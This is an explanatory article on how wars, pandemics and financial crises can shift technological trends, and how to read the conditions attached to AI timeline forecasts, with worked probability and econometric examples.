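# How wars, pandemics and financial crises have changed technological trends, and how to use that record in AI forecasts

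## Conditional and unconditional forecasts

AI forecasters estimate when artificial intelligence will reach particular milestones, such as writing software without human help or outperforming people at every job. They use surveys of researchers, growth in computing power and spending, and tests of what current systems can do. Most of these methods extrapolate recent growth, which assumes that chip factories will keep running and investors will keep paying. Wars, pandemics and financial crises have disrupted such trends in other fields, and have occasionally made a technology arrive sooner than it otherwise would have.

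Suppose a forecaster publishes a 50% chance that an AI milestone arrives by 2035 if nothing disrupts science. A civil servant or investor who plans on "50% by 2035" has dropped the condition, and so ignores futures in which a war closes the chip factories or a crash ends the funding. Unless such events are impossible or would make no difference to AI, the figure in the plan is wrong by an amount that could be small or large.

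### Probabilities spread over dates

Nobody knows the year in which a milestone will arrive, so a careful forecaster gives some probability to 2028, some to 2029 and so on, with perhaps a little left for "never". The result is a probability distribution over dates. Adding up the probabilities from the earliest year to any given date gives the chance that the milestone has arrived by then. This total reaches 10% at the 10th percentile, 50% at the median and 90% at the 90th percentile, which leaves one chance in ten that the milestone arrives later still or never.

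*What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a short note on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across the board), explains why an ordinary average doesn't work for AGI timelines. Anyone who puts some probability on AGI never arriving, say because of a catastrophe or a permanent ban, has no finite average date, because "never" counts as infinitely late. The median still works as long as the probability of "never" is less than half.

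Real distributions are very wide. In *Broad timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) describes Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo is known for expecting advanced AI soon, and the single most likely year in the forecast is 2028, yet Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The 10th percentile is 2027, the median is 2030 and the 90th percentile is sometime after 2050. Ord argues that if Kokotajlo said "four years", almost everyone would hear "between three and five", and that most people treat a named year as a deadline after which they can complain that nothing has happened.

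Journalists have also confused a forecast's most likely year with its median. Kokotajlo belongs to the AI Futures Project, a research group that published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, in April 2025. When the group later revised its dates, several newspapers compared its old most likely year with its new median and reported the whole difference as a change of mind. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* sets the two measures side by side to clear up the confusion. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to about the end of 2030, but the scenario's title year was not the median when it was published.

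### With and without the condition

A conditional forecast is a probability or date that applies only if a stated condition is met. An unconditional forecast allows for everything that might happen. In AI forecasts, the condition is usually that no major disruption occurs. A disruption here is a war, pandemic, financial crisis or similar shock from outside the technology that is large enough to affect research or production. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, the documentation for its forecasting software, explains that the condition describes the world in which the outcome happens.

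In an invented example, a forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance of arriving by 2035 if no disruption occurs before then, and a 20% chance if one does. These are conditional forecasts. The chance of a disruption is 20%. In a hundred possible futures with those proportions, the milestone arrives by 2035 in 40 of the 80 without a disruption and in 4 of the 20 with one, so the unconditional forecast is 44%.

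| | Futures | Milestone arrives by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| No disruption | 80 | 40 |
| Disruption | 20 | 4 |
| All futures | 100 | 44 |

The unconditional forecast is therefore 44%. In symbols, with M for the milestone and D for a disruption:

P(M) = P(no D) × P(M if no D) + P(D) × P(M if D) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44

The gap between 50% and 44% is the chance of a disruption (0.2) multiplied by the difference it would make (0.3), or six percentage points. A forecaster who is unsure whether the undisrupted figure should be 40% or 60% might reasonably ignore a gap that small, but it grows in proportion to the chance of disruption. If that chance were 50%, the same two conditional figures would give an unconditional forecast of 35%.

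Dropping the condition from a forecast has caused trouble outside AI. In February 2021 Australia's central bank announced that it would not raise its main interest rate until inflation was sustainably between 2% and 3%, which it did not expect before 2024 at the earliest. Inflation returned much sooner, and the bank raised the rate in May 2022. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Review of the RBA's Approach to Forward Guidance* acknowledges that many people took the announcement as a promise and thought the bank had broken it. The review notes that a date is easier to understand and remember than a set of conditions. The board had considered describing the uncertainty more fully but worried that this would "muddy" the message. Broker Daily, a trade publication, reports that the bank's governor, Philip Lowe, told a senator that the public had heard "2024" and "didn't hear the conditionality".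 Central Banking's *RBA governor apologises over forward guidance* reports that Lowe also apologised to people who had relied on the guidance when taking out mortgages.

The parallel with AI is imperfect because the bank set the interest rate itself, so its listeners had more reason to take the forecast as a promise than readers of an AI forecast would. Still, the bank gave the condition plainly in the same statement as the date, and people remembered the date without the condition.

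### Why forecasters use conditions at all

One reason forecasters use conditions despite these problems is that their expertise may not cover the events being excluded. Someone who builds AI systems may have a well-informed view of how fast the technology can improve but no special insight into the Chinese navy or the bond market. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey whose main question includes a no-disruption condition, warns that AI researchers may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that shape AI's path.

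The other reason is that a condition isolates the technical question. Two people who disagree about the chance of a war can still share one estimate of how AI would develop in peacetime, and each can then adjust it for the risk of war. The AI Futures Project adopted this approach in its second-quarter update for 2026. Its forecasts now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without government slowdowns or outside shocks. The group considers this more informative than trying to guess how likely various degrees of slowdown are. It also acknowledges that it had not been clear about this before. Its supplementary materials implied an adjustment for non-technical delays, while some of its forecasters explicitly assumed that there would be none.

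Climate scientists long ago gave the two kinds of statement different names. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, distinguishes projections from predictions and defines a projection as conditional on assumptions, for example about future economic development, that may or may not come true. The Swiss National Centre for Climate Services' *Projection* reproduces the definition, and the IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages* adds that a projection becomes a forecast once someone labels it "most likely". AI forecasters have no customary pair of words like this, so the condition has to be stated alongside the number, and people often leave it out when they repeat the number.

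A conditional forecast cannot fully separate technology from other events. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay on how a Chinese attack on Taiwan would affect AI, points out that a war could change the pace of AI, and that progress in AI could also change China's decision about whether to start one. If rapid progress makes war more likely, then the futures without a war are disproportionately those in which AI moved slowly, and a forecast for those futures will show slower progress than the technology is capable of. The essay accepts that a model may reasonably leave out outside shocks, but asks forecasters to flag the omission and to estimate the chance of such shocks where it is significant.

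### Exponential growth and doubling time

Many AI forecasts are based on a trend, the path that some measure of output or performance has been following, and the trend is usually exponential. A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every equal period. The increases get larger as the quantity grows, but the doubling time stays the same. For slow growth, the doubling time is roughly 70 divided by the percentage, so a quantity growing at 7% a year doubles in about ten years. After ten doublings it is 1,024 times its original size.

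People are bad at estimating exponential growth by intuition, and the size of their error depends on how the question is asked. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, gave 459 students at Swiss universities an imaginary epidemic of 974 cases and asked them not to use calculators. Some students were told that cases grew by 26% a day and asked how many there would be in 30 days. Their median answer was 15,000, when the correct answer is about a million. Others were told that cases doubled every three days, which is the same growth rate, and their median answer was 256,000. When the question was instead how long the epidemic would take to reach a million cases, the median answer was 30 days, which is correct.

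The students also judged the benefit of slowing the epidemic so that cases doubled every eight days instead of every three. Of those who worked with growth rates and case numbers, 94% underestimated the benefit, compared with 36% of those who worked with doubling times and days gained. An epidemic is very different from AI research and the subjects were all students, but the result is a good reason to describe a disruption by its delay (how much later a milestone arrives than it would have otherwise) instead of by the output lost.

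AI forecasts often use doubling times. One common measure is the time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that an AI system completes about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster's review of predictions made in early 2026, starts from a model with a horizon of about five hours on software tasks. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, so simple extrapolation gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The forecaster allowed for a recent speed-up and chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of around 15, but this forecast still proved too low.

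The same arithmetic can start from a target and give a date. The AI Futures Project wants to know when AI will program so well that a leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Kokotajlo estimates that AI already makes engineers at these companies twice as fast, and that the milestone corresponds to making them about twenty times as fast. A multiplier of one means no help, so the group subtracts one and extrapolates the remainder, which has to grow from 1 to 19, or about four and a quarter doublings. If each doubling takes five months, as Kokotajlo estimates, the milestone is about 21 months away.

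That calculation assumes a constant doubling time. If a shock lengthened it to ten months, the wait would be about three and a half years. A shock can also reduce a quantity without changing its later growth rate. Losing half of the current level then delays the trend by exactly one doubling time, which is five months for a trend that doubles every five months and a decade for one that doubles every ten years.

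### What a reader needs when the condition may fail

Converting a conditional forecast into an unconditional one requires estimates of the chance that the condition fails and of the size and direction of the effect if it does. The evidence for these estimates may be much stronger for some than for others, as with a war over Taiwan.

Forecasters can take a starting estimate of the chance of an invasion of Taiwan from Manifold, an online prediction market. When *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* appeared, traders there put the probability at around 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The essay describes the first figure as perhaps a bit high. Neither figure seems to have covered a blockade, which could also cut off the supply of chips.

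Estimates of the size of the effect are much further apart. The essay cites one report in which other manufacturers need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips. It also cites a discussion in which world production of microprocessors falls to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The first estimate might delay a forecast milestone by a year or two. The second would undermine almost any forecast that relies on growth in compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems.

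Even the direction of the war's effect on AI can be hard to forecast. A shortage of chips would almost certainly slow AI down, but the essay also describes a scenario in which governments recognise AI's importance in the middle of the war and start secret crash programmes, which would push towards faster progress. Forecasters tend to prepare for the failure they already have in mind. In late 2020 and for much of 2021, the Reserve Bank of Australia focused on guarding against the worst outcomes and said nothing in public about what it would do if the economy recovered faster than expected. In November 2021, six months before the bank raised rates, its governor acknowledged that they might have to rise before 2024, but the public had already fixed on 2024 after hearing it mentioned repeatedly.

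In the invented example, a disruption that raised the chance of the milestone to 70% would move the forecast from 50% up to 54%, instead of down to 44%. A reader who knows only that a disruption has a 20% chance can still work out that the forecast must lie between 40%, if every disruption rules the milestone out, and 60%, if every disruption brings it about in time. Narrowing that range requires evidence about how past disruptions affected science and industry.

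## How to find the condition in a published AI forecast

Before applying the historical record to a forecast, a reader has to know which disruptions the forecaster left out. Forecasters seldom state this in the same sentence as the number. It may be in a subtitle, the wording of a survey question, the definition of the milestone, or an appendix published a year later.

### The survey of 2,778 AI researchers

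In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked people who had published at six leading AI venues when machines would overtake humans. The dates they predicted are now mainly of historical interest, but the survey's wording shows how much a forecast can depend on a single line in the question.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) includes a question about when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were told to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". In the previous year's questionnaire (AI Impacts, 2022), the same instruction appears directly above the request for a number of years, so respondents were unlikely to miss it. Under that assumption, the 1,714 answers combined gave a 10% chance of the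 milestone by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

The instruction leaves a lot undefined, so respondents had to interpret it for themselves and probably did so differently. "Major" has no threshold. "Human scientific activity" is so broad that a collapse in AI funding might not count if the rest of science carried on. A chip factory's closure would hurt AI research, but making chips isn't scientific activity. A law against training large AI systems could count as a disruption of science or simply as a policy. "Negative" excludes only harmful shocks, so forecasts could still allow for a wartime crash programme that sped up AI.

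AI Impacts asked other participants about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. This question did not include the instruction. The 774 answers put the chance of full automation at 10% by 2037 and at 50% only by 2116.

The 69-year gap between the two medians is odd, because machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. In their January 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues mentioned the missing instruction and said that respondents who expected major disruption could conceivably have caused the gap. In the October 2025 journal version, they still list the instruction among the differences between the questions, but they no longer suggest outright that expected disruption might explain the gap.

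Rough arithmetic suggests that disruption doesn't explain much of it. Suppose, using an invented figure, that the chance of reaching the milestone by 2116 without disruption was 80%. To lower that to 50%, respondents would have had to assign a 37.5% chance to a disruption that ruled out the milestone for the whole period, which is most of a century (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). A pandemic that delayed AI research by five years would lower the chance by far less.

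The wording of a question also changed the survey's dates, even when the condition stayed the same. Half the respondents named the years by which they would give a milestone a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. Everyone got the same instruction on the machine-intelligence question, but the 50% point was 17 years away with the first method and 34 with the second. The order of questions differed too, because people who gave a date for full automation had just considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one. So the gap between the 2047 date, which assumes no disruption, and the 2116 date, which has no such condition, is not an estimate of how long disruption would delay AI.

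Both questions include another condition in their definition of the milestone. AI Impacts told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". A law that stopped companies from using AI at work would therefore not delay either milestone, but a law that stopped AI research might.

The no-disruption condition became less visible as people reported the results. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* states it in the same sentence as the result, which is 36.6 years "conditional on" undisrupted scientific activity. The corresponding page for 2023 states the condition with the question but doesn't repeat it when reporting a 50% chance by 2047. The preprint's abstract words the condition as "if science continues undisrupted", which is stricter than the original because it omits "major" and "negative".

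Some press reports dropped or changed the condition. VentureBeat included it when it first gave the 2047 date but left it out when it repeated the date further down. The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community* changed it to scientific progress continuing "unabated". That is a different assumption, because progress can slow without any disruption if good ideas run short. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* and the Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) both gave the 50% figure without the condition. The Examiner article also wrongly described 2047 as the date when AI would beat humans at the 39 sample tasks elsewhere in the survey. Readers who see a survey date in the news can check the survey question for the condition.

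### The AI 2027 timelines forecast

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) has its condition in the subtitle. It accompanied the *AI 2027* scenario and estimates when a leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. Lifland and Jurkovic assume no large-scale catastrophe, such as a solar flare, a pandemic or nuclear war. They also assume no slowdown, whether imposed by governments or chosen by companies, and no significant supply chain disruption.

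This list is far more specific than the survey's instruction, but it omits financial crises and conventional wars. A war over Taiwan, though, would almost certainly break the chip supply chain and so fall under the last item.

Lifland and Jurkovic built two models. One extends the trend in time horizons. The other, "benchmarks and gaps", estimates when AI will reach the top of a set of AI research tasks, then adds time for each difference between those tasks and real engineering work. They also gave "all-things-considered" forecasts, which combine the models with other influences "such as geopolitics and macroeconomics". Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch contributed dates. The table gives the medians from April 2025, with the 10th and 90th percentiles in brackets.

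| Forecaster | Time-horizon model | Benchmarks-and-gaps model | All things considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Nikola Jurkovic | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) |
| FutureSearch | none | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The subtitle and the last column are hard to reconcile. If the condition covers every number in the document, "geopolitics" can only mean mild political events, such as a trade dispute that makes chips somewhat more expensive, because the condition excludes catastrophes, slowdowns and supply disruptions. "Macroeconomics" can cover more, because the subtitle doesn't exclude a recession or a funding crash. Alternatively, the last column might be an unconditional forecast that takes wars and pandemics into account. The document supports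 either reading.

The last two columns differ by two years for Lifland and by one year each for Jurkovic and FutureSearch. Lifland later explained the two years mainly by a fear that the model contained mistakes. In the AI Futures Project's mid-2026 update, Lifland recalls pushing the forecast later than the model's output because of "unknown unknowns", and being glad to have done so. This is evidence against reading the differences as an allowance for disruption.

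A note added in December 2025 describes a bug that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up its own development along the way, which shifted the model's median by about nine months. Lifland had already revised the benchmarks-and-gaps model in May 2025, moving its median from 2028 to 2030, the same year as his all-things-considered forecast from April. That revision removed the two-year difference, although nobody had changed their mind about the chance of a war.

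Jurkovic's figures support the same conclusion. Allowing for rare but serious disruptions should mostly push the late end of a forecast later, but Jurkovic's 90th percentile moves earlier, from 2044 in the benchmarks-and-gaps model to 2040 in the all-things-considered forecast. Presumably the time-horizon model, with a 90th percentile of 2033, made it earlier. Whatever Jurkovic added for geopolitics was too small to offset that.

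FutureSearch's later dates come from a technical disagreement. For each difference between the test tasks and real engineering, the forecasters estimated how many months of progress AI would need at its 2024 pace. FutureSearch allowed about 18 months for AI to learn to work without ready-made feedback such as automated tests, while Lifland allowed 6 and Jurkovic 3. It allowed 11 months for handling large, complicated codebases, while the other two each allowed 3. The medians for all seven differences add up to about 75 months for FutureSearch, 43 for Lifland and 33 for Jurkovic. Medians don't add exactly, but the totals are far enough apart to explain a later date without geopolitics.

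The forecasters may have allowed more than one or two years for disruption, because each figure is a net result. A forecaster who added two years for a possible recession and subtracted one for some other reason would show a difference of one year.

### "As fast as is technically feasible"

Some of the confusion over the last column was the forecasters' own. The AI Futures Project published its mid-2026 update, by Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, on 16 August. In the appendix, they admit that they made different assumptions about slowdowns and "hadn't thought much about this". They have edited the older documents to fit the new condition, that progress goes "as fast as is technically feasible".

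The new condition comes with only one example, a government intervening to slow AI down. Read literally, though, it also excludes any war, pandemic or crash that would hold AI back, since progress would then be slower than the technology allows. It doesn't exclude a shock that leaves AI's pace unchanged.

The phrase's assumption about money is less clear. In practice, the condition seems to mean that investment follows its expected path and nobody deliberately slows the work. A funding crash would break that path, but readers have to infer that the condition excludes one. The condition can't mean unlimited budgets, even though progress could always go faster if investors spent ten times as much, because the forecast's model takes projected computing power as an input. Halstead remarks that these projections date from the previous December and that expectations for spending on AI infrastructure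 have risen since.

The update still uses the label "all-things-considered", but with a narrower meaning. Lifland still moves the model's dates later, because of possible modelling errors and because training data may run short. Halstead lowers the model's probability of an automated coder (AI that a company would keep over its human engineers) by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%, partly because a model so confident is probably missing something. None of these adjustments is for war or recession. The authors explicitly left disruption out, so a reader who takes the label literally would wrongly conclude that the forecast needs no further adjustment for it.

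The change of condition also makes forecasts harder to compare over time. The group reports that its forecasts became slightly earlier between April and August 2026. New evidence about AI may explain most of that shift, but any forecaster who stopped allowing for slowdowns would also have moved to an earlier date, and the update doesn't separate the two effects. The same caution applies to comparing the group's newer dates with those of 2025.

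### Forecasts with no stated condition

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters (skilled forecasters) and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May 2026 on artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercially available system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The report's heading gives a median forecast that AGI will occur by 2050, and the report mentions no assumption about disruption.

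The 2050 date does have a condition, but of another sort. Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. They then gave a year *if* that happened, and the median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The heading leaves out the "if". Putting it back means multiplying each of these chances by 0.8:

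| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Chance overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065, so the date in the heading is several years too early to be the unconditional median. This result is approximate because it comes from multiplying the medians of two separate sets of answers.

The report excludes no scenarios, so its forecast is unconditional and should account for wars and pandemics. A catastrophe that prevented AGI this century should be part of the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive, and one that merely delayed it should make the forecast years later. A ban on selling such systems would count too, because the definition requires the system to be commercially available. However, the panellists may not have considered catastrophes and bans when they answered.

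The panel's experts do think such events are possible. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's next round, from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert also gave a 15% chance, if AI progresses rapidly, that a catastrophe from any cause would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. Lifland and Jurkovic's subtitle excludes catastrophes on that scale, and it would exclude a release restriction that slowed AI down. The panel's AGI question allows both, so the panel's dates would differ somewhat from Lifland and Jurkovic's even if everyone agreed about the technology.

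About 1,900 people have contributed to *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus. In late 2026 their combined estimate was 15 April 2030. The date is given without any condition, but the factors that users have listed beneath it include a Chinese war with Taiwan, an AI funding collapse and strong American regulation. At least some contributors therefore treat disruptions as part of the question. Readers can't tell from the page how much these possibilities affected the combined estimate.

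When a forecast states no condition, it is harder to tell what the forecast covers. It is most naturally read as already allowing for everything, so anyone who subtracts a further amount for war risk may count the same risk twice. But people who answer a question about AI may think only about AI, and then their forecast has an unstated condition. A reader can sometimes check this in the forecasters' written reasons. If those don't mention wars or crashes, the forecasters probably made only a small allowance for them.

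### A checklist

Readers can usually find the condition by asking these five questions. If the answer to one is unclear from the wording, working through both possible answers is safer than picking the convenient one.

1. Which events does the forecaster exclude? Lists of examples are rarely complete, so it helps to test the wording against a few specific cases: a war that cuts off chips, a pandemic, a crash in AI funding. Lifland and Jurkovic's subtitle clearly covers the first two and not the third. A reader who wants to add recession risk to Lifland's 2030 date should therefore do it twice, once assuming that "macroeconomics" already includes it and once assuming that it doesn't.

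2. How severe must the event be? "Major", "significant" and "large-scale" have no agreed size, and mild recessions are much more common than depressions. The reader has to supply a threshold that someone could check afterwards, such as world output of advanced chips falling by half for a year.

3. Until when must the condition hold? Forecasters hardly ever give an end date, and the sensible reading is that it must hold until the milestone arrives or the forecast's date passes. This makes the condition much more demanding for later dates. In the 2023 survey, the 10% chance by 2027 required about four undisrupted years and the 50% chance by 2047 required about 24. If a major disruption had a 2% chance of starting in any year (an invented figure), the condition would hold with a probability of 92% over the shorter period and 62% over the longer one.

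4. Do government slowdowns count? The AI Futures Project excludes them, the panel's AGI question includes them, and the 2023 survey is silent. Even an explicit answer can leave doubtful cases. On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this as a restriction on release, because the models were already out. Someone using a forecast that assumes "no government slowdown" would have to decide whether an order of that kind breaks the assumption, given that it limited who could use the models and not how fast the company could build the next ones.

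5. Does the condition exclude the event itself, or only its effect on the date? Lifland and Jurkovic assume that no large-scale catastrophe happens, so a pandemic breaks their condition even if AI companies work straight through it. The AI Futures Project's newer condition fails only if something slows AI down, and a pandemic that made no difference would leave it intact. Suppose a war has a 20% chance of happening and half of such wars would slow AI. A condition of "no war" then fails 20% of the time, while "no slowdown from war" fails 10% of the time. Applying the 20% to the second condition would double the correction.

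## How to measure what a disruption did to a trend

Studies of past disruptions usually report how far output, such as papers, patents or factory goods, fell below what people expected. Converting that loss into a delay takes a few lines of algebra. Deciding what output would have been without the disruption is harder, and economists have argued about it since the early 1980s.

### Turning lost output into delay

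On a graph of its logarithm against time, a quantity that grows exponentially follows a straight line:

ln y = a + g·t

Here y is output, t is time in years, a is the starting level on the logarithmic scale and g is the slope. When growth is slow, g is close to the annual growth rate. For example, growth of 4.1% a year gives a g of 0.040. g always equals 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the doubling time in years.

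Suppose a milestone arrives when output reaches a certain level. If a disruption causes only a temporary dip, output returns to its earlier trend, and any milestone due after the recovery arrives on time. A milestone due during the dip arrives late, but no later than the end of the recovery.

After a permanent level loss, output follows a line with the old slope in a lower position. If output falls by a share s, the line drops by −ln(1 − s). Growth makes up g of that distance each year, so output reaches any given level late by:

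delay = −ln(1 − s) / g

The same percentage loss therefore causes a longer delay when growth is slower. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020) estimate in *Growth rates of modern science* that the world's stock of scientific publications has doubled every 17.3 years on average since the seventeenth century. A permanent 40% loss delays a quantity growing at that rate by about 12.7 years (0.511 / 0.0401), but delays one that doubles every year by only about nine months (0.511 / 0.693 = 0.74 years).

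A disruption can also change how fast output grows. Suppose growth runs at a fraction k of its old rate for d years and then returns to normal. On the logarithmic scale output has risen by k·g·d when it would otherwise have risen by g·d. Dividing the shortfall by g gives:

delay = (1 − k)·d

If a trend runs at half speed for six years, so that each doubling takes twice as long, it ends up three years behind its old path, whatever its usual growth rate. A quantity that normally doubles every 17.3 years ends up 11% below that path, while one that normally doubles every year ends up 87.5% below, because it has missed three doublings. So a large one-off loss may matter little in a fast-growing field, but a few years at half speed delay it by as much time as they would any other field.

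If the growth rate never returns to normal, the delay depends on how far away the milestone was. A milestone that was ten years away takes twenty years if the growth rate halves. If the disruption instead raises the growth rate by a quarter, the milestone takes eight years, so the delay is minus two years.

| Outcome | Path after the disruption | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary dip | Back to the old line | None after the recovery |
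| Permanent level loss of share s | Old growth rate, lower line | −ln(1 − s) / g |
| Growth at k times the old rate for d years | Old growth rate afterwards, on a lower or higher line | (1 − k)·d |
| Lasting slope change, down (k below 1) or up (k above 1) | Growth at k times the old rate from then on | T·(1/k − 1), for a milestone that was T years away |

### Choosing the path without the disruption

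All of these formulas compare what happened with a counterfactual, the path that output would have followed without the disruption. Nobody can observe that path, and the one an analyst chooses can determine the result.

In an invented example, an economy grows by 3% a year for decades, then booms at 5% a year for five years, then crashes. Five years after the crash, output has just returned to its pre-crash level. By that comparison, it has fully recovered. But if the old 3% trend is extended to the same date, output is 5% below it, a delay of about a year and nine months. If the 5% boom trend is extended instead, output is 22% below it, a delay of five years.

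The 3% line seems the most reasonable of the three, but choosing it depends on a judgement about whether the boom could have lasted. Investors tend to think it can while they are in one. *Growth Dynamics* (Cerra and Saxena, 2008) found strong evidence, across a large set of rich and poor countries, of excessive optimism about growth before financial crises. A counterfactual based on the last few years before a crash will therefore tend to exaggerate the damage.

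When you measure also matters. A year after a shock, a temporary dip can look identical to a permanent loss. Twenty years later the two are easy to tell apart, but by then other events have also affected the trend.

### Does output return to its trend?

The economists' dispute is about whether the old line has any pull on output at all. In one model, output fluctuates around a fixed line and always drifts back to it. In the other, each year's output starts from the previous year's level and adds normal growth plus a random surprise:

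ln y(this year) = ln y(last year) + g + surprise

Nothing in this equation pulls output back, so a bad year lowers output in every later year. Economists say such a series has a "unit root", because last year's level carries over with a weight of exactly one. *Trends and random walks in macroeconomic time series* (Nelson and Plosser, 1982) examined 14 long-run economic series and found evidence of a unit root in 13. If the finding is right, a shock of any size normally causes a permanent loss.

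The two models are hard to tell apart over short periods. Christiano (1988), in *Searching for a Break in GNP*, fitted both kinds to US gross national product (GNP), a measure of total output, from 1948 to 1987. In the model with a fixed line, an unexpected 1% fall lowers expected output a year later by 1.3%, and the effect then slowly fades away. In the other model, it lowers expected output a year later by 1.6%, and output stays that much lower permanently. The choice of model therefore makes little difference to a one-year forecast, but a twenty-year forecast shows a delay only under the second model. Rudebusch (1992), in *Trends and Random Walks in Macroeconomic Time Series*, reexamined Nelson and Plosser's evidence and concluded that the usual tests could not distinguish the two models.

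Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, proposed a compromise in which output returns to a trend line, but a rare large event can change the line. Perron allowed one break in each series. The break was a sudden drop in level at the 1929 crash for Nelson and Plosser's data, and a change in slope at the 1973 oil price shock for quarterly US output after the Second World War. With these breaks included, Perron could reject the unit root for 11 of Nelson and Plosser's 14 series and for the postwar series. On this account, the 1929 crash and the oil shock were the only shocks with lasting effects.

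This dispute is mostly about ordinary recessions. On major disruptions, both sides give forecasters a similar warning, since the 1929 crash permanently lowers output in Perron's model too. However, Perron's result depends on the paper's stated assumption that the crash and the post-1973 slowdown came from outside the normal process that generates economic ups and downs.

Using data from many countries reduces the reliance on one or two American events. Cerra and Saxena found that output losses from financial crises and some kinds of political crisis were highly persistent. Output partly rebounded after civil wars but did not rebound significantly after financial crises. Teulings and Zubanov, in *Is Economic Recovery a Myth?*, objected that such estimates are very sensitive to errors in the statistical model. They used a more robust method on 99 countries between 1974 and 2001, and still found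 that an average banking crisis reduced output by around 10%. If that loss is permanent, it sets an economy growing at 3% a year back by about three and a half years.

A temporary shock can plausibly cause a permanent loss, an effect economists call hysteresis. *Hysteresis and Business Cycles*, by Cerra, Fatás and Saxena, reviews models in which a recession cuts research spending or stops workers from learning on the job, and the economy never makes up the lost growth. It also describes models in which recessions leave output on a higher path than before by closing uncompetitive firms and freeing idle people for research.

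The best evidence for a full return comes from unemployment. *A Plucking Model of Business Cycles* (Dupraz, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) shows that rises in US unemployment are followed by falls of similar size. The name comes from Milton Friedman, who compared the economy to a string stretched along the underside of a board. The further someone plucks the string down, the further it springs back.

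But unemployment can recover when output doesn't, because people who give up looking for work no longer count as unemployed. Furlanetto, Lepetit and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Hysteresis Effects*, found that some recessions permanently lowered employment and investment, partly by driving people out of the labour force, but left output per worker largely unaffected. The same recession can therefore do permanent damage by one measure and almost none by another. A technology forecast should use whichever measure its milestone depends on. If that is the total amount of research, a loss of researchers matters even if those who remain are as productive as before.

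### Fitting lines to the data

Researchers commonly look for these effects with segmented regression, which fits separate straight lines to the periods before and after a break. One equation can cover both a drop in level and a change in slope:

ln y = a + g·t + b·D + c·D·(t − t₀)

Here t₀ is the date of the break, and D is 0 before it and 1 afterwards. The number b is the jump at the break, and c is the change in slope. A 40% loss, for example, gives a b of −0.51. If b and c are both zero, the disruption had no lasting effect on the trend.

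Some versions of the method can't detect a sudden jump or drop. Bornmann and colleagues, for example, require each line to start where the previous one ended. If a war destroyed a third of a country's laboratories overnight, their model could show the loss only as a period of slower growth.

The main weakness of segmented regression is that researchers usually pick the break date after looking at the graph. Any series with random ups and downs will seem to bend at some date, and that bend will often be statistically significant in a test designed for a date fixed in advance.

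Christiano measured how serious this problem is. The usual test computes an F statistic, and researchers accept a break if it exceeds a threshold that it should exceed by chance only 5% of the time. For the US output data, the textbook threshold was 3.1, and five dates between 1950 and 1981 passed it. Christiano generated 1,000 artificial histories from a model with an unbroken trend and tested every possible date in each. When the researcher could pick the date with the largest F statistic, the threshold had to be 10.2 to keep false alarms at 5%. The largest F statistic in the real data was 6.14, and a little over 40% of the artificial histories had one at least that large.

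A threshold of 10.2 is very cautious and could miss a real break, as Christiano acknowledges. But milder corrections for the same problem, including one that limited the search to the 1970s, also gave no convincing evidence of a break.

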